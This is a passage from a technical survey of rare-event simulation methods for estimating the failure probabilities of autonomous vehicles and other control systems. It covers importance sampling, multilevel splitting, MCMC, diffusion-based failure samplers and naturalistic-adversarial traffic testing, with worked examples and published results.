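The same condition rules out false zeros. Applying T repeatedly never raises such a ṽ, and after k applications the result is at least the probability of failing within k steps. So ṽ is never below v, and ṽ(s₁) is an upper bound on μ that requires no simulated runs.

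For the safety margin, 1/9ᵐ meets the condition. The ratio is 0.9 at margin 3, where growth ends the run, and 1 at the other two margins. No weight exceeds 1/729, so C is 1.125 and at most 13 runs are needed for a relative error of 10%. A single run actually has a relative error of about 4%. If dynamic programming starts the undecided states at 1 instead of 0, its table also meets the condition after every sweep, so the computation can stop early and the table will still meet it.

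The direct-path guesses break the condition, since their ratio is 1.09, and yet they work well. Blanchet and Glynn (2008), in *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks*, proved a more flexible version with a second function, h. If h is at least 1 everywhere and

Tṽ(s) · Σ p(x|s) ṽ(s') h(s') ≤ h(s) ṽ(s)²

in every state from which a run continues, the average squared weight is at most h(s₁)ṽ(s₁)². They call h a Lyapunov function, after the functions that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. For the direct-path guesses, h can be 1.237 at margin 1 and 1.495 at margins 2 and 3. The bound is then 1.495 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.487 × 10⁻⁶ for μ², which limits the relative error of a single run to about 7%.

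Blanchet and Glynn needed this for problems such as the ruin of an insurer, which a single enormous claim may cause. They cite a proof that no fixed rule is efficient for an important class of such problems. They built ṽ from a known approximation of the ruin probability and proved that the relative error of a single run goes to zero as ruin becomes rarer.

Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, treat the choice of policy as a game. In each state, the tester chooses the tilt to keep the average squared weight small, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances to make it large. The Isaacs equation gives the outcome when both play optimally. It is hard to solve, but a subsolution, which need only satisfy the equation as an inequality, is enough to construct a policy and analyse its variance. *On Lyapunov inequalities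 and subsolutions for efficient importance sampling* derives subsolutions as a limit of a Lyapunov inequality, which connects the two theories.

*Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks* (Dupuis, Sezer and Wang, 2007) uses subsolutions to design state-dependent policies for networks of queues, where the standard fixed tilt fails with as few as two queues in series. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (Gao, 2025) also starts from a control problem, for systems with continuous random noise, and fits the solution with the cross-entropy method.

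The game-based results apply in the limit as the event becomes ever rarer, and a scheme that is optimal in that limit can still perform poorly at the probabilities a tester faces. *Nonasymptotic performance analysis of importance sampling schemes for small noise diffusions* identifies the source of this poor performance. The Lyapunov condition applies at any probability, but a tester must check it in every state, including those that no run visits. This is feasible for a small model but not for a commercial planner inside a black-box simulator.

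### Mixing in ordinary runs

A defensive mixture, which Dietrich and colleagues used for starting states, also works for whole runs. Before each run, the tester chooses the learned policy with probability α and the ordinary disturbance probabilities otherwise. The weights are again at most 1/(1−α), so the average squared weight is at most μ/(1−α). The estimate is therefore never much worse than one from plain simulation with (1−α)N runs.

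In the sensor example with the lower limit at −0.5, making half of the runs ordinary reduces the number needed for a relative error of 10% from 2.5 × 10¹⁹ to about 1,200. But ordinary runs don't find a rare mode that the policy misses. If 500,000 of a million runs are ordinary and a failure mode never appears, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the mode's probability is below 6 × 10⁻⁶. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling did not help on the pendulum. They suggest that this was partly because the ordinary runs never produced a fall.

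The tester has to choose between the policy and the ordinary probabilities once per run. If the policy instead mixes in 10% of the ordinary probabilities at every step, each step's weight is at most 10, but the limit for a run of 100 steps is 10¹⁰⁰. A floor on the disturbance probabilities, such as the δ in Accelerated Policy Evaluation, has the same weakness. It removes the permanent bias by making every failure possible again, but it doesn't make the missing failures common enough to appear.

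In the lane with ṽ = 0 on the left, a floor of 0.001 means that one run in a thousand starts on the left. If the policy then uses the ordinary probabilities, one in 820 of those runs hits the left barrier. A test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain no left collision, and its estimate would then be half of μ. A single left collision would have a weight of 500 and raise the estimate to 0.5, about 400 times the true value.

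### Several proposals

With several proposals, the tester can weight each run by dividing p(τ) by the average probability the proposals assign to that run, as PG-AIS does. With M proposals, a run's weight is at most M times its weight under the proposal that assigns it the highest probability. Corso and colleagues cite a proof that this gives a lower variance than dividing only by the probability under the proposal that produced the run, although it takes more computation.

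The sensor example shows how this differs from mixing in ordinary runs. The last row uses one tilt towards each limit.

| Proposal | Runs for 10% error, lower limit −0.5 | Runs for 10% error, lower limit −0.25 | Usual estimate from 10,000 runs, lower limit −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 350 million | 170 million | 0 |
| Upward tilt | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Half of μ |
| Half upward tilt, half ordinary | 1,200 | 170 million | Half of μ |
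| Upward and downward tilts | 1,200 | 570 | Close to μ |

Only the two tilts work when the failures are equally probable, and choosing them required knowing that there was a second way to fail. Learned proposals are trained without this knowledge and may all concentrate on the same failures.

In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train the proposals to stay apart. Each proposal starts as a bell curve, and one shared normalizing flow bends them all into more complicated shapes. The training objective rewards a close fit to a smoothed version of the failure distribution and a large Jensen–Shannon divergence between each proposal and the whole mixture. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they coincide. During training, a share of the samples comes from a very broad distribution, to find failures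 that the mixture doesn't yet cover. Helal and Elvira recommend starting this share at 30% to 50% and lowering it to 5% to 15%.

In one test, the rare event occurs when the product of two standard normal variables is at least 10 in absolute value, which has probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. This happens in four separate regions. With four proposals, the typical error was 3.3% when each training round used 50 samples and 1.4% when it used 1,000. With two proposals, the errors were 51% and 38% for the same batch sizes. Training took 700 rounds, so the runs with the larger batches required 700,000 evaluations. Plain simulation with that many evaluations would have an error of about 36%.

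In this test, using too few proposals eliminated the method's advantage over plain simulation, although Helal and Elvira say that it needs no prior knowledge of the number of failure modes. Using more proposals can also increase the error. In another test, four proposals had twice the error of two with 50 samples per round, and did better only with more samples per round.

The repulsion keeps the proposals different from one another but doesn't ensure that they cover every failure. Two proposals can cover parts of the same failure mode while none covers another. The final estimate also omits the broad distribution, so its weights have no upper bound. The method did well on a problem with 300 inputs and a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, where its estimates varied by 13%. But it draws all the inputs at once, so it can't respond to the state during a run as a disturbance policy can.

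### What diagnostics can detect

The effective sample size shows how evenly the weight is spread over the runs in the sample. A low value means that a few runs determine the estimate, but the estimate can still be badly wrong when the value is high. In the truck example, the effective sample size was 1,000 when the sample missed nine-tenths of the risk, and it fell to 1.1 as soon as one of the missing collisions appeared. A tester who repeats a test until the value is high will therefore select the samples that miss the drift.

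Training the policy again from a different random start can reveal a missed mode if the new policy produces other failures. The two estimates may still agree, though. For the pendulum, a policy that produces only left falls and one that produces only right falls both give an estimate of half of μ, so the tester has to compare the failures themselves.

The restarts may also all miss the same failures. The cross-entropy method's estimates were near zero at the intersections Xu and colleagues tested, and they hardly varied across five random seeds.

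Restarts are more useful as a set of proposals than as a check. The tester can keep every trained policy, draw some simulation runs from each, and weight each run using its average probability under all the policies. If each restart is independently equally likely to find the left or the right falls, five restarts will find both with probability 15/16.

### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

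Dietrich and colleagues proved a finite-sample bound that stays valid when the proposal misses a failure mode, but using it to certify a very low failure rate takes more runs than plain simulation would if none of its runs failed.

Even a sharper formula could do no better than plain simulation if the failures could be anywhere. The runs that can happen in ordinary operation can be divided into a million groups, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Any proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to at most one, so it gives at least one group a probability of 10⁻⁶ or less. If all the failures of an unknown system could be in that group, ruling them out with 95% confidence takes about three million runs, as many as plain simulation needs.

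Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure probability with far fewer runs, but it can't guarantee an upper limit on that probability with fewer runs unless the tester knows something about where failures can occur. Checking that Tṽ ≤ ṽ in every state of a model provides this knowledge, but the resulting limit on μ is only as reliable as the model.

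## Sampling whole disturbance sequences instead

When a simulator doesn't expose the state that a per-state policy needs, a tester can treat the full list of disturbances in a run as a single object. If the disturbances are the only source of randomness, the list determines the run, so sampling from f means drawing failing lists in proportion to their ordinary probability. As the first section explained, a bell curve over 400 position errors does this badly, but other methods can handle lists of that length.

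### Altering one failing run to get another

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one disturbance sequence, proposes a random change, simulates the result, and accepts or rejects the change using the same Metropolis–Hastings rule as SPAIS. If the proposed changes are equally likely in both directions, a failing run's score is its ordinary probability and a safe run's score is zero, so a chain at a failing run never moves to a safe one. The rule uses only the ratio of two scores, so μ cancels. If the chain can reach every failure, the runs it visits follow f in the long term.

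In the lane with two barriers, a chain that changes one push at a time can't reach every failure. Reversing any single push in a left collision gives either another left collision or a safe run, so a chain that starts on the left stays there. In a long sequence of 400 errors, a large random change almost always turns a failure into a safe run, and small changes take many simulations to produce a failure that looks different.

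Derivatives make long sequences easier to sample. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses them to move the sequence like a ball rolling over a surface whose shape depends on the target probability, so it can change the sequence a lot in one move and still end at a plausible failure. The simulator must supply the derivative of the outcome with respect to every disturbance. In 2023, Delecki and colleagues applied the method to three simulated systems. They replaced the sharp failure condition with a narrow bell curve over the distance to failure, so that derivatives can also guide safe runs toward failure. To find separate failure modes, they ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting sequences.

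| Test | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs (no derivatives) | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander, hard landing | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

The table shows the share of samples that failed. On the pendulum, 10,000 samples took 22 minutes with derivatives and 2 minutes in plain simulation, so the method found about 30 times as many failures per minute. The real gain is smaller because successive samples in a chain resemble each other. The lander's controller acted on a filtered estimate of the lander's position and speed. The method didn't need access to that estimate because it worked only with the noise sequence.

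The chains found pendulum falls in both directions, but probably not in their true proportions. Falls in the positive direction had an average log-probability of −28.1, and those in the negative direction −17.4, so the overall average of −24.7 implies that about two-thirds of the sampled falls were positive. Failures from plain simulation are exact draws from f, and their average of −18.4 implies that only about a tenth were positive, though this estimate is rough because there were only about 30 falls. The shares probably differ because each chain stays near the kind of fall it first finds, and the number of chains that find each kind doesn't depend on its probability.

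Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, warn that chains may be slow to move between well-separated failures. They suggest starting with a milder version of the target distribution and sharpening it gradually. They also use sampling to repair systems, alternating between disturbances that defeat the current design and designs that withstand those disturbances. Their method needed up to half as many iterations as sampling without derivatives, but they caution that large discontinuities in the simulator can hurt methods that use derivatives. They sample each disturbance in proportion to its probability times the exponential of its cost, so severe failures are more common in their samples than under f.

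### Copying the runs that come closest

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of events that are not rare. In the safety-margin example, a collision from margin 3 requires the margin to reach 2, then 1, then 0. Suppose a tester simulates 2,500 runs from margin 3, and about 10% reach margin 2. The tester then starts 2,500 new runs from margin 2, of which 11.0% reach margin 1, and another 2,500 from margin 1, of which 11.1% collide. Multiplying the three shares gives a collision probability of 1/820. This estimate has a relative error of 10% and takes 7,500 runs, while plain simulation needs 81,900 runs for the same error.

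All disturbances keep their ordinary probabilities, so there are no importance weights. The tester has to be able to draw disturbances from p(x|s) but doesn't need a formula for it.

*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version of splitting that sets its thresholds from the simulated runs. The algorithm simulates N runs and scores each by the closest it came to failure. It then discards the run with the lowest score, copies another run up to the moment it passed that score, and simulates the rest of the copy with new disturbances. It repeats this until every run fails. If this takes J replacements, the estimate of μ is (1−1/N)ᴶ, and the final runs are approximate draws from f.

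The score that gives the lowest variance is v itself, which chemists call the committor. With this score, all runs at a given threshold have the same chance of failing, so it doesn't matter which one the method copies. With a score based on distance, the method might copy a run in which the truck is close to the other vehicle but already braking hard. The best version of splitting and the zero-variance policy therefore depend on the same function, as *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) points out.

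With v as the score and a large N, the relative variance of the estimate is log(1/μ)/N. For μ = 10⁻⁵, a relative error of 10% requires about 1,150 initial runs and 13,300 replacements, or 14,400 simulations in total, compared with ten million for plain simulation.

A bad approximation of v is less dangerous here than in importance sampling. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) states that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any N. Cérou and colleagues proved that, for continuous random motion and large N, its variance is at most twice that of plain simulation with N runs. But this bound is weak when N is small. With 1,000 runs and μ = 10⁻⁵, it allows a relative error of 1,400%.

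The final failures are also less varied than the same number of independent failures would be, because copies of a run share its early disturbances. In the ideal case with N = 1,000 and μ = 10⁻⁵, they descend from only about 80 of the original runs.

### A driver-assistance system in sun and rain

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They tested it on a simulated highway with five other vehicles and varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. A run lasted at most ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision (the time until impact at current speeds) fell below 0.1 seconds.

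Their version, which engineers call subset simulation, treats all the random inputs to a run as one object. In each round, it discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of others, and alters the copies using Markov chain Monte Carlo. If each round discards half the runs, reaching a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 takes about 13 rounds.

The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 simulated miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. For events more common than about one in a thousand, plain simulation was more efficient. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures and used it as an importance sampling proposal. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even counting the runs used for splitting. The reference value came from 160,000 plain runs, which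 would contain only about 16 failures, so it is uncertain by about 25%.

The failures formed four groups, combining sun or rain with low or high relative speed. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planner used this estimate poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would have missed this failure. The simulator had no radar, so a real car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

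*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) combines splitting with derivatives. It replaces the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows with a run's distance from failure, and raises the penalty in stages. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the runs at each stage. Comparing the runs from successive stages gives the ratio between the total probabilities of the two penalised distributions. Multiplying these ratios together, and then by the share of final runs that fail, gives an estimate of μ, which a Markov chain that samples only from f can't provide.

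Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. They named scenarios with many variables as the main limitation.

### Retraining a generative model on less safe runs

In 2024, Delecki and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a generative model from a method called diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to known examples. In DiFS, the examples are disturbance sequences, each with a robustness value that measures how close its run came to failure. The model learns to generate sequences for a requested robustness value.

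DiFS first trains the model on ordinary runs, then repeats four steps:

1. It generates sequences for robustness values spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
2. It simulates them and records the robustness they actually reached.
3. It lowers the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, such as the least safe half, falls below it.
4. It adds the new runs to a stored collection and retrains the model on all the runs that meet the previous threshold.

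The method doesn't use importance weights, but requesting a robustness value partly makes up for this. Among runs with exactly the same robustness, an ideal model would reproduce the ordinary proportions, however often the tester requested that value. But a real model makes errors, and the sequences it generates become training data for the next round. The algorithm doesn't correct the resulting proportions.

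Besides the lander and the F-16, Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on a pendulum, a road intersection and a two-dimensional toy problem. The table shows the plain simulations that supplied the true failures for comparison.

| System | Random values per run | Failure | Plain runs | Estimated μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | Leans more than 30 degrees | 20 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Road intersection | 96 | Two cars come too close | 6 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
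| Lunar lander | 400 | Lands outside the pad | 2 billion | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | Hits the ground | 10 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lander results are the strongest evidence for DiFS. The plain simulation runs took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. DiFS reached its 67% failure rate on the lander with 100,000 training runs. The same number of plain runs would have had about a 5% chance of producing a single failure. A cross-entropy method with two bell curves found no failures on the lander. On the F-16, that method covered 34% of the true failures on average, compared with 98% for DiFS, and its coverage varied widely between training runs.

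Coverage depends little on whether the proportions are right, because one generated run near a true failure is enough to count that failure as covered. A second measure, density, is higher when generated failures lie where true ones are common, and would be about 1 for a perfect sampler. DiFS scored 0.65 on the lander and 0.89 on the F-16. These results show that DiFS finds varied, realistic failures, but they are weaker evidence that it produces each kind at its true rate.

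Two later projects also varied the starting positions and speeds. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained a model to generate failures at a four-way intersection. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used a similar set-up and needed about 800 million plain runs over three weeks to collect some 5,000 failures for comparison. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a learned danger score to steer a diffusion model towards failure and interprets this as exponential tilting. It proves that the steering makes failures more common if the score ranks runs well enough, which is weaker than proving that the method samples from f.

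### The commercial truck planner

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published the first test of adaptive stress testing and DiFS on a commercial driving planner. Torc Robotics supported the work, and three of its employees were co-authors. In the cut-in scenario from the first section, the researchers injected the position errors through a messaging link and left the planning software unchanged.

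Each method had 1,000 training runs. Adaptive stress testing took just under 9 hours to train and DiFS took 13. The table shows the evaluation results.

| | Plain simulation | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collision rate | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of collisions | None | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared relative speed at impact | None | 165 | 115 |
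| Computing time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Cloud cost per collision | None | $0.023 | $0.518 |

Both methods found collisions that plain simulation had missed. Adaptive stress testing needed far less computation to find them, but the collisions it found were far less plausible. The gap of 1,380 in log-probability corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. Log-probability is summed only up to the moment of collision, so some of the gap could come from differences in run length.

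This gap also shows that adaptive stress testing didn't reach its goal of finding the most probable collision, which should be at least as probable as a typical DiFS collision. Limited training and the reward settings are possible causes. In preliminary tests, raising the fixed penalty for safe runs from 500 to 10,000 increased the failure rate from 45% to 96% and lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360.

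DiFS also had very little training. It started with 500 ordinary runs and retrained after one more batch of 500, whereas the 2024 experiments used batches of 10,000 and up to 100,000 runs in total. A sampler that matched f would produce a failure on every run, but about 97% of the DiFS runs ended safely. A tester can discard the safe runs, and the remaining collisions could still be in the right proportions to each other, but nine collisions are too few to check this, and there are no failures from plain simulation to compare them with.

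The study also doesn't estimate μ. Although its title includes "importance sampling", it reports no importance weights to correct the collision rates. The only direct evidence is still the 2,000 plain runs, which are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

### Which collisions the truck could have avoided

Warner and colleagues divided the nine DiFS collisions by the braking needed to avoid them. Four would have required more than 7 m/s², the truck's maximum, so they classed these as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

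The division depends on when the required deceleration is measured. For a truck closing on a vehicle in its lane, this is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, and it grows without bound just before impact. On average, the required deceleration passed the limit 0.23 seconds before a collision. A collision that was unavoidable by then may still have happened because the planner failed to brake two seconds earlier. Even if the labels are right, five out of nine is compatible with a true share of planner failures from 21% to 86%.

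### Patterns in the noise

Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among a set of sequences, to find out what the collisions had in common. They applied it to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, grouped the results into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical noise sequence, which they called an "eigenfailure". These three sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so an engineer can replay them instead of inspecting all 300 failures.

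The position errors along the road varied more than the sideways errors, which followed a consistent pattern. Warner and colleagues concluded that errors along the road matter more to the outcome, but the analysis doesn't establish this because the noise model already makes those errors larger. The consistent sideways pattern could equally mean that a collision requires it. Rerunning the collisions with one type of error removed would directly test which type matters more.

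The clusters reflect the adversary's tendencies as well as the truck's weaknesses. Warner and colleagues found that a collision required a leftward bias in the noise, but that the adversary also added an unnecessary rightward bias before impact. They didn't apply the analysis to the more plausible DiFS collisions, of which there were only nine.

They also tried the trained adversary on two shifted scenarios, with the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter. All 100 runs in each ended in a collision. This shows that a policy can carry over to similar starting conditions, though only for the improbable noise this adversary produces. They didn't test DiFS on the shifted scenarios.

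### Choosing between sequences and policies

| | Per-state policy | Markov chain | Splitting | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting position | Reusable if v covers it | New chains | New set of runs | Reusable if training varied the starts |
| Long runs | Small errors multiply | Slow without derivatives | Copies share early disturbances | Worked with 1,200 values |
| Several failure modes | Covers those the policy has learned | Chains may get the proportions wrong | Depends on the score and number of runs | Good coverage, proportions uncertain |
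| Access needed | State at every step | Disturbance probabilities, and derivatives for the fast version | Score, and a restart or replay | One robustness value per run |
| Estimate of μ | Yes | Only with added stages | Yes | Not as published |

A per-state policy is most useful when a tester has many starting positions and can read the state. Sampling whole sequences makes more sense when the tester can't see the planner's internal estimates, because the tester can still inject a list of errors and measure the smallest gap. Long runs alone are no reason to prefer whole sequences, since SPAIS handled 1,200 disturbances per run on its version of the F-16 problem.

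Splitting could supply the estimate that the truck study lacks. If the simulator can't restart midway, the tester can replay a run's early disturbances and then draw new ones, as long as the same disturbances always produce the same run. If μ were 10⁻⁵ and the score were as good as v, the 14,400 simulations would take about eight days on one machine and cost about $230, compared with $157,000 for plain simulation. The smallest gap is a cruder score than v, so splitting would cost more than $230 in practice.

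## What the disturbance model decides

The failure probability μ depends on both the simulator and the disturbance model, whether a tester uses a per-state policy, splitting or plain simulation. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), for example, defines a crash rate as the probability of a crash when other drivers' actions follow an assumed "naturalistic distribution". If real drivers or sensors behave differently from the model, the true failure rate may be far from μ and the true mix of failures far from f. More runs don't reduce this error, because they all use the same assumed probabilities.

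### Small changes in the odds

Suppose a system can fail either through a single disturbance with probability 10⁻⁸ or through a combination of three independent disturbances, each with probability 0.001. The second failure happens once in a billion runs. If each of its three disturbances is really ten times as likely, it happens once in a million runs, a thousand times as often.

| | Assumed probabilities | Every disturbance ten times as likely |
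|---|---|---|
| Triple failure | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Single failure | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total, μ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of triple failures | 9% | 91% |

A team that relied on the assumed probabilities would repair the single failure first and remove only 9% of the real risk.

Samples from f show which disturbance probabilities affect μ most. If one disturbance becomes c times as probable, a failing run in which it occurs n times becomes about cⁿ times as probable, so μ is multiplied by about the average of cⁿ over f. The probabilities of disturbances that occur several times in a typical failure therefore need careful measurement.

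Assumptions about independence can matter even more. In the earlier example with 400 sensor errors, the system fails if their average reaches 0.25, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Raising every standard deviation by 10% makes this about ten times as likely. If the standard deviations stay the same but every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the probability rises to 1.3%, about 44,000 times the original. A tester would hardly notice such a correlation between two errors, but it makes the standard deviation of the average more than double what it would be if the errors were independent.

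### Where the probabilities come from

The easiest source of disturbance probabilities is expert judgement, which Corso and colleagues used for the left turn while noting that real driving data should set them. An engineer can still roughly check an assumed probability against ordinary driving. For example, a chance of 0.001 per 0.18-second step means that another driver changes their mind about turning every three minutes on average. Dawson and Fan allow either a distribution estimated from historical data or one built from limits on where the system will operate. Such limits can exclude impossible disturbances, but they don't determine how likely the remaining ones are.

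Warner and colleagues treated their noise model for the commercial truck as an upper bound set by a sensor requirement. Real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware. They argue that with a sensor that meets the requirement, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in simulation, which holds only if smaller errors are always safer and real errors don't persist longer than simulated ones. They sum the log-probability over time steps, which treats the errors at different steps as independent. But a real sensor could stay within the limit at every step and still place the other vehicle too far to the left for several seconds.

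A tester can also fit the probabilities to data. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, point out that many simulators don't reveal the probabilities of their disturbances, and that errors in camera images or laser scans have too many dimensions to search directly. They instead ran the simulator several times, compared the perception software's output with the true scene, and fitted a model of how likely each error is given the true state. The model is only as realistic as the simulated sensors, and a few runs capture typical errors better than rare ones.

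Aviation testers use encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft manoeuvre as they approach each other and are usually fitted to radar tracks. Measured tracks are useful because the estimated conflict probability can depend heavily on the assumed size of the disturbances. In the earlier example of one aircraft climbing towards another's path, a rough calculation gives a conflict probability of 0.0007 when the random vertical accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 foot per second squared. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 increases the probability to 0.017, about 24 times as high.

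### Traffic built from recordings

Recorded traffic offers much more data. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used recordings from instrumented cars in two University of Michigan projects. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s in daylight on dry roads, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

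Feng and colleagues sorted the recorded driving data into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes with one vehicle alongside. Each simulated driver has 33 possible manoeuvres: 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s², and a lane change to either side. The probability of manoeuvre x in state s, p(x|s), is its share of the manoeuvres recorded in that state. Every vehicle draws a manoeuvre from these probabilities once a second, independently of the others. They call the result the naturalistic driving environment.

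Over about 20,000 km of simulated driving, the speeds and gaps had nearly the same distributions as in the recordings. This comparison covers typical driving, but crashes depend on manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings or missing from them. If drivers in some state make a dangerous manoeuvre once in a million times, a tester needs about three million recordings of that state for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A manoeuvre that is missing from the recordings gets probability zero, so the simulation leaves out every crash that requires it.

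### One vehicle at a time

Feng and colleagues let traffic behave normally except at critical moments, when they change the behaviour of one vehicle. They call this version the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Redrawing every vehicle's manoeuvre at every step instead would multiply small errors across many vehicles and steps.

At each step, they calculate a criticality for every manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle:

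criticality = p(x|s) × estimated probability of a crash after x

This is the product pQ from the earlier sections, with an estimate in place of Q. Adding it up over a vehicle's manoeuvres gives the estimated probability that this vehicle and the tested car will crash. The vehicle with the largest total, if that total exceeds a threshold, draws its manoeuvre from

q(x|s) = ε p(x|s) + (1−ε) × criticality of x / total criticality

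The second term is the policy pQ/v for that vehicle, and the first keeps every recorded manoeuvre possible.

Suppose a vehicle cuts in with probability 0.001 and brakes hard with probability 0.01. The probability of a crash is 0.05 after a cut-in and 0.001 after hard braking, so the criticalities are 0.00005 and 0.00001. With ε = 0.5, the vehicle cuts in 42% of the time and brakes hard 9% of the time. A run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.42, or 0.0024, if the vehicle cuts in, and by 2 if it does neither.

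The system under test is a black box, so Feng and colleagues estimated the crash probabilities with a surrogate made from standard driver models. For one car following another, they computed the estimates with reinforcement learning in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they predicted the tested car's next manoeuvre and averaged the estimates for the car-following situations that could result.

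They altered only 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres around one test car and 1.5% around another, or about six per mile. This low frequency limits the weights even though the mixing happens at every critical moment. With ε = 0.5, each critical moment can at most double a run's weight, and a 400-metre run has one or two such moments on average.

The table shows how many runs each car needed for a 90% confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate.

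| | Car using standard driver models | Car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Runs in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs in altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | About 500-fold | About 6,000-fold |

The gain was larger for the car that resembled the surrogate less, so the method doesn't need a close copy of the system under test. The size of that gain is uncertain, because when Feng and colleagues repeated the test ten times for each of three values of ε, the trained car needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, compared with 23,200 in the table. A test that stops as soon as its interval looks narrow can stop before a rare crash with a large weight appears.

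### Learning from critical moments only

The mixing weight ε was the same at every critical moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose how often the selected vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre. The criticality still determines which vehicle acts and what it does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly at this kind of task because almost every step is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning discards the uneventful steps and joins the critical ones together, as if each led directly to the next. A state is uncritical if the expected outcome is the same whichever manoeuvre the vehicle chooses. If that outcome is v(s), the state's average contribution to the policy gradient is

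v(s) Σ π(x|s) ∇ log π(x|s) = v(s) ∇ Σ π(x|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Discarding the state therefore removes noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify critical states approximately, using a cautious estimate of the crash risk over about the next second.

In a first trial, the network controlled eight vehicles and was trained to make the tested car crash. It learned to do this with dense learning, which discarded 99.3% of the steps, but made no progress when trained on all the data with the same algorithm.

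For estimating crash rates, the reward has to favour precise estimates instead of frequent crashes. If b is the policy that generates the training runs and π the one being learned, the reward for a run that crashes is

−[p(τ)/π(τ)] × [p(τ)/b(τ)]

and a safe run gets zero. Averaging over runs from b gives −Σ p(τ)²/π(τ), summed over all crashes. This is minus the second moment of the estimate under π, so the highest reward corresponds to the lowest variance.

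When the network generated its own training runs, the crash rate during training rose, but the resulting policy underestimated μ. In that set-up, a policy can improve its reward by no longer sampling the crashes that are hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore kept b fixed, with a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

On a two-lane highway, testing with 400-metre runs took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. The reduction ranged from 940-fold to 2,300-fold for other highways and distances up to 25 km, and was 2,370-fold in a simulation of a real German roundabout. On the two-lane highway, 0.32% of runs in the altered traffic crashed. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rate of each crash type agreed with ordinary simulation within the precision of the test. But the 234 million ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes,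 so their overall crash rate is uncertain by about 16% and the rates of individual types by more.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that unaltered traffic would have required more than 20 million. To keep these trials short, they used simplified driver models instead of traffic based on recordings. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests bypassed its perception.

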